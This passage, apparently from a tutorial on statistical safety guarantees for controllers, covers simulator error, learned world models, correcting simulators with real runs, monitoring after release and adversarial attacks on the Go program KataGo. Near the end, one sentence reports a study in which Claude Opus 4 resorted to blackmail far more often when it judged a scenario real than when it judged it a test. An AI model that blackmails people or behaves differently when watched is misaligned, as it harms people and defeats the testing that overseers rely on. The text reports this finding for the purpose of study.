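An analyst who trusts the rest of the model can do far better. By the Okamoto bound, about 74,000 observed steps, or two hours of driving, are enough to estimate the chance of an outward step to within 0.005 with 95 per cent confidence. If that chance is between 0.195 and 0.205, the exact calculation gives a crash probability between 0.0032 and 0.0057. When nobody can measure the conditions well, repeating a test under harsher ones, as the Racetrack team did with a more slippery road, serves the same purpose. Neither method helps if the simulator omits a way the system can fail.

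### Errors that grow and errors that fade

Total variation is a poor measure for positions on a continuous scale. If a deterministic simulator always places the vehicle a millimetre too far to the left, its prediction never exactly matches the true position. The total variation distance is then 1, the highest possible value, although a millimetre hardly matters.

It is more useful here to measure how far apart the predicted and true states are. Suppose the simulator adds an error of at most e at each step, and the real system multiplies an existing difference by at most K. If both experience the same disturbances, the difference after T steps is at most

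e · (1 + K + K² + … + Kᵀ⁻¹).

With e at 1 millimetre and K at 0.9, the difference never exceeds 10 millimetres, however long the drive. With K at 1, it can reach 100 millimetres after 100 steps. With K at 1.1, the limit after 100 steps is about 138 metres.

If a controller steadily corrects deviations, K stays below 1 and a simulator can be useful over long horizons. Any simulated run that meets its requirement by more than 10 millimetres would then also meet it in reality. However, the analyst has to establish K for the vehicle and network together, and K can be very large at a position where the network abruptly changes its command.

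### Learned world models

Many robotics teams now use a *learned world model* instead of a hand-written simulator. This is a neural network trained on recordings to predict the next state, or the next few camera images, from the recent past and the controller's action. In a long simulation, it receives its own predictions as input, so its errors can accumulate.

Li, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *SmallWorlds*, measured this for four kinds of network on simple physics, games and robot tasks. Each network received 10 true steps and then predicted the next 90 without correction. MoSim was the most accurate on most of the physics tasks, but its error started low and grew exponentially as the horizon lengthened. They suggest that MoSim can do little to correct its errors because it predicts each state only from the one before. An analyst who had compared the networks only on short predictions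 might well have chosen it.

Errors are easy to see in video models of robot arms. *Persistent Robot World Models* (Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues, 2026) shows a bowl dissolving into a shapeless blob within seconds. The original model generates five frames at a time from the previous six. In training those six are always real, but in a long simulation they are the model's own output, with flaws that were absent from the training data. The team therefore trained the model further on its own predictions. It generated up to nine clips in a row, then 16 alternative continuations, and was trained to favour those closest to the real recording. The retrained model did better than the original in about 98 per cent of image-quality comparisons, but a good-looking video can still show the wrong outcome.

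The horizons in such studies are short compared with a 10,000-step drive. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), one type of model began to deviate after 50 steps, and by step 100 its predictions were severely corrupted in all three examples from a set of long tasks. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) points out that the number of predictions matters more than the number of steps. A model that predicts five steps at a time needs 2,000 predictions for a 10,000-step drive. Software can be set to make that many, but this doesn't show that the later ones are reliable. Researchers have found several ways to slow the build-up of errors, but according to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), none eliminates it.

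World models can rank controllers well. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates for six controllers, with 90 sessions per controller. The model replayed the actions from the real sessions, so the test excluded the errors that arise in a closed loop when a wrong image leads the controller to a wrong action.

In *ProWorld* (2026), the controllers did react to the generated images. Across 12 combinations of controller and task, the correlation was 0.95, and the line that best fitted the results was

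predicted success = 0.82 × real success + 10.5 percentage points.

On this line, a controller that always fails appears to succeed in about 11 per cent of runs, and one that never fails appears to fail in about 7 per cent. Correlation doesn't reveal such errors, because it stays the same if all the predicted rates shift by the same amount or shrink by the same factor. Errors of this size would hide a crash probability of 0.0043.

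Predicted success rates can be too high or too low. The baseline model in *DreamTrue* (2026) often showed a completed grasp after the gripper had missed. Its success rates differed from the true rates, which came from a conventional simulator, by an average of 12.9 percentage points. Further training reduced this error to 7.1 points. In *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026), models without additional training tended to underestimate success, and the predicted rates in *Mem-World* (2026) were also generally too low.

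An average can also be roughly right when the individual predictions are useless. *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* (2026) tested two models on 105 real episodes, and one predicted failure for every episode that had succeeded. Its estimated success rates for the seven controllers were still off by only 7.6 points on average, presumably because few episodes succeeded.

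### Correcting a simulator with real runs

A small number of real runs can measure the simulator's error directly. *Prediction-powered inference* does this in four steps:

1. Draw a large number of starting conditions at random from those expected in use.
2. Run the controller in the simulator from all of them, and in reality from n of them chosen at random.
3. For these n pairs, calculate the average of the real result minus the simulated one.
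4. Add this correction to the average of all the simulated results.

The correction cancels the simulator's bias on average, however large it is. With many simulated runs, the variance of the estimate is close to the variance of the differences divided by n. The simulator therefore helps only if the differences vary less than the real results do.

The *control variates* method multiplies the simulated results by a constant before subtracting them. With unlimited simulation and the best constant, the variance of the estimate is 1 − ρ² times that from real runs alone, where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. A correlation of 0.9 reduces the variance by 81 per cent, but a correlation of 0.5 reduces it by only 25 per cent.

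*Sim2Val* (2025) applied control variates to real driving, using a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes. For the average closest distance to another vehicle at junctions, 138 paired runs gave as narrow an interval as 807 real runs alone. The correlation between the paired results was above 0.9 because each simulation reproduced a particular recorded scene.

The gain was smaller for robot arms. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) tested how well controllers picked up toy kitchen items, most of them unseen in training. The researchers combined 60 paired trials with up to 700 further simulations for one controller and about 2,100 for another.

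| Controller and test | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on one task, varied objects | 0.72 | over 25% |
| General-purpose, four positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| General-purpose, three easier positions | −0.05 | none |

Adding simulated trials narrowed the intervals, but even with 50,000 of them, the intervals did not shrink below a limit set by the 60 paired trials. The guarantee also requires all test conditions to come from the same distribution, which held only approximately because the additional simulated objects came from a different collection.

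Badithela and colleagues prove that their intervals are sound for any number of trials under this condition. They warn that the usual intervals for control variates are not, because these rely on a variance estimated from few pairs. In their experiments, adding simulations could worsen the coverage of the usual intervals.

Neither method would help much with the lane-keeping vehicle. Every drive starts in the middle of the lane, and chance during the drive decides whether it crashes, so the results of real and simulated drives are uncorrelated. If the real crash probability is 0.055 and the simulated one 0.0043, the variance of the difference is about 0.056, compared with 0.052 for the real result alone. Prediction-powered inference would correct the bias but give a slightly wider interval than the real drives alone. To get a useful correlation, the analyst would have to record the gusts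 during each real drive and replay them in the simulator.

Rare failures are difficult to estimate even with a good simulator. If the real and simulated verdicts agree in all of 700 pairs, the upper limit on their disagreement rate is still 0.43 per cent by the rule of three. If none of the 700 real drives crashed, those drives alone give the same upper limit on the crash probability, without any simulator.

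### Allowing for a stated amount of change

If no real runs from the new conditions are available, the analyst can state how far conditions may differ from the test and widen the estimate to cover every case within that range.

This works well for starting conditions. If no start is more than L times as common in use as in the test, the crash probability in use is at most L times the one in the test. The lane-keeping vehicle crashes within 1,000 steps with probability 0.034 when it starts at a random deviation from 0 to 9. If any of these starts may be up to twice as common in use, the crash probability in use is at most 0.068. No value of L covers a start that occurs in use but never in the test, so the test has to include every kind of start at least occasionally.

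If the analyst knows only that the total variation distance between the two distributions is at most d, the crash probability can rise by up to d. For rare failures, that increase is often too large. A distance of 0.01 would raise the limit from 0.0043 to 0.0143.

*Robust conformal prediction* makes a similar allowance when it sets a limit for the next run's score. If the new distribution of scores may be at a distance of up to d from the old one, the limit could fail d more often, so its position among the n sorted calibration scores moves up from (n + 1)(1 − α) to

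(n + 1)(1 − α + d), rounded up.

With 99 runs, α = 0.05 and d = 0.03, the analyst takes the 98th score instead of the 95th. For the lane-keeping vehicle over 1,000 steps, this usually raises the limit on deviation from 6 to 7. With d = 0.05, the analyst would need the 100th score, but there are only 99, so the method gives no limit.

*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) developed this idea for requirements in signal temporal logic. During a run, its method predicts the final margin and subtracts an allowance for prediction error and changed conditions. The guarantee holds for any predictor if the user knows an upper limit on the change. The tests used a simulated robot arm. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) extends the approach to requirements that also involve space.

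It is hard to know what limit to state. When the chance of an outward step rises from 0.2 to 0.25, the distributions of the largest deviation over 1,000 steps are about 0.4 apart, far more than the method can allow for at α = 0.05. The distributions of whole 10,000-step runs are almost 1 apart, because a run has about 2,000 outward steps at the lower chance and about 2,500 at the higher, each give or take roughly 40. The distributions of verdicts are only 0.051 apart, but that distance is the change in crash probability, which is what the analyst wanted to find out.

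### Monitoring after release

Data from actual use can show whether the claim still holds. The team should decide before release which result will make them withdraw the claim. Otherwise they may be tempted to explain away each crash.

The imaginary gambler from the section on confidence bounds provides a suitable rule. Suppose the claim is that a 10,000-step drive crashes with probability at most 0.01. The gambler now bets that crashes are more frequent, so each drive multiplies the fortune by

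1 + λ(Y − 0.01).

With λ = 4.5, a crash (Y = 1) multiplies the fortune by about 5.5, and a safe drive (Y = 0) reduces it by 4.5 per cent. The team withdraws the claim when the fortune reaches 20. If the claim is true for every drive, regardless of what happened on earlier drives, the chance that the team ever withdraws it is at most 5 per cent.

If the true crash probability is 0.055, the fortune reaches 20 after about 70 drives on average, and about four of these end in a crash. The team can usually get an earlier warning by monitoring near misses. In the simulator, 2.7 per cent of 1,000-step drives reach deviation 7, compared with about 14 per cent on the windier road. A similar bet against the claim that at most 3 per cent reach it needs about 30 of these 1,000-step drives, or 50 minutes of driving, and the chance of a crash in that time is less than one in five. The team still has to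 count crashes, because monitoring near misses works only for failures that build up gradually.

A long good record delays the alarm because the fortune shrinks while the claim is true. If the crash probability is 0.0043 for 1,000 drives and then rises to 0.055, the fortune takes about 850 more drives to reach 20. This delay matters if conditions can change later, for example through tyre wear or slow drift in the controller's memory. The team can shorten it by starting a new bet every month. If twelve bets share the allowed 5 per cent, each must reach 240 instead of 20, which takes about 125 drives.

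### Surroundings that respond to the controller

The controller can also change the conditions it operates in. If other drivers notice that the vehicle always gives way, they may cut in more often and force it towards the edge of the lane. Recordings from before the release would not contain this behaviour. A gradual release, with monitoring at each stage, gives the team a chance to measure it while few vehicles use the controller.

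The problem is worse if an adversary is looking for weaknesses. Suppose the adversary could choose on which fifth of the steps the wind pushes the lane-keeping vehicle outwards. The average wind would be the same as in the test, but the adversary could make the first ten pushes consecutive and cause a crash within ten steps.

KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, using less than 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo itself. This adversary won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, although it loses to human amateurs. It lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captures the ring, a strategy that human experts could copy. KataGo's record against ordinary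 opponents therefore gave no upper limit on how often it would lose to an opponent trained to exploit its weaknesses.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. For the first, KataGo's developer had added hand-made positions with such rings to its training. For the second, the team trained another version over nine rounds, with attacker and defender taking turns to train. For the third, the team built a new Go program on a transformer, a different type of neural network. They then trained new adversaries against each defence. In the table, search is roughly the number of positions the defender examines before each move.

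| Defence | Defender's search | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, attacked by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, attacked by the same adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds, attacked by the adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
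| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, and more search often helped. After training on hand-made positions, KataGo defended well against the original adversary, so a retest with the old attack would have made the problem look solved. Yet the adversary that won 91 per cent of its games used a new trick that did not involve a ring, and it was trained with only 6 per cent of the effort used to train the defender.

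These results are two years old. KataGo's first official release with transformer networks came out in July 2026, and no one seems to have published a test of such attacks on them yet.

A trained adversary can show that a controller is vulnerable, but its failure to find a weakness doesn't prove that there is none. A report can still state how much effort went into training the adversary, what it could control and how often it won. These details give readers a better idea of the risk than another thousand games against ordinary opponents would.

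Some language-model agents behave differently when they recognise a test. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it said the scenario was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those where it said it was being evaluated.

### What a report must state

Readers can judge a guarantee only if they know exactly what the team tested and how. For the lane-keeping vehicle, that information fits in a short table.

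| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Controller version | The saved network of 3 March, which always takes its preferred action and has no memory |
| Distribution | Every drive starts in the middle of the lane; the chance of an outward step is 0.2, from 74,000 steps recorded on one road in calm weather; nobody is trying to cause a crash |
| Horizon | 10,000 steps, or about 17 minutes |
| Property | The deviation stays below 10 throughout the drive |
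| Method | Plain sampling in a simulator, with a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval |
| Stopping rule | 10,000 runs, fixed in advance |
| All runs | 43 crashes, 9,907 safe drives and 50 runs that ended early because of a software error; no other version or requirement tested |

Readers can see from the entry for the distribution that the result may not apply in a storm. If the team used a learned world model or combined real and simulated runs, the entry for the method should also give the number of real runs and how closely the simulated results matched them.

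Leaving out the 50 incomplete runs gives an upper limit of about 0.0058 on the crash probability. That limit could be too low, because the software error may be more likely when the vehicle is in trouble, for example if the simulator cannot handle extreme positions. Counting all 50 runs as crashes raises the limit to 0.0114.
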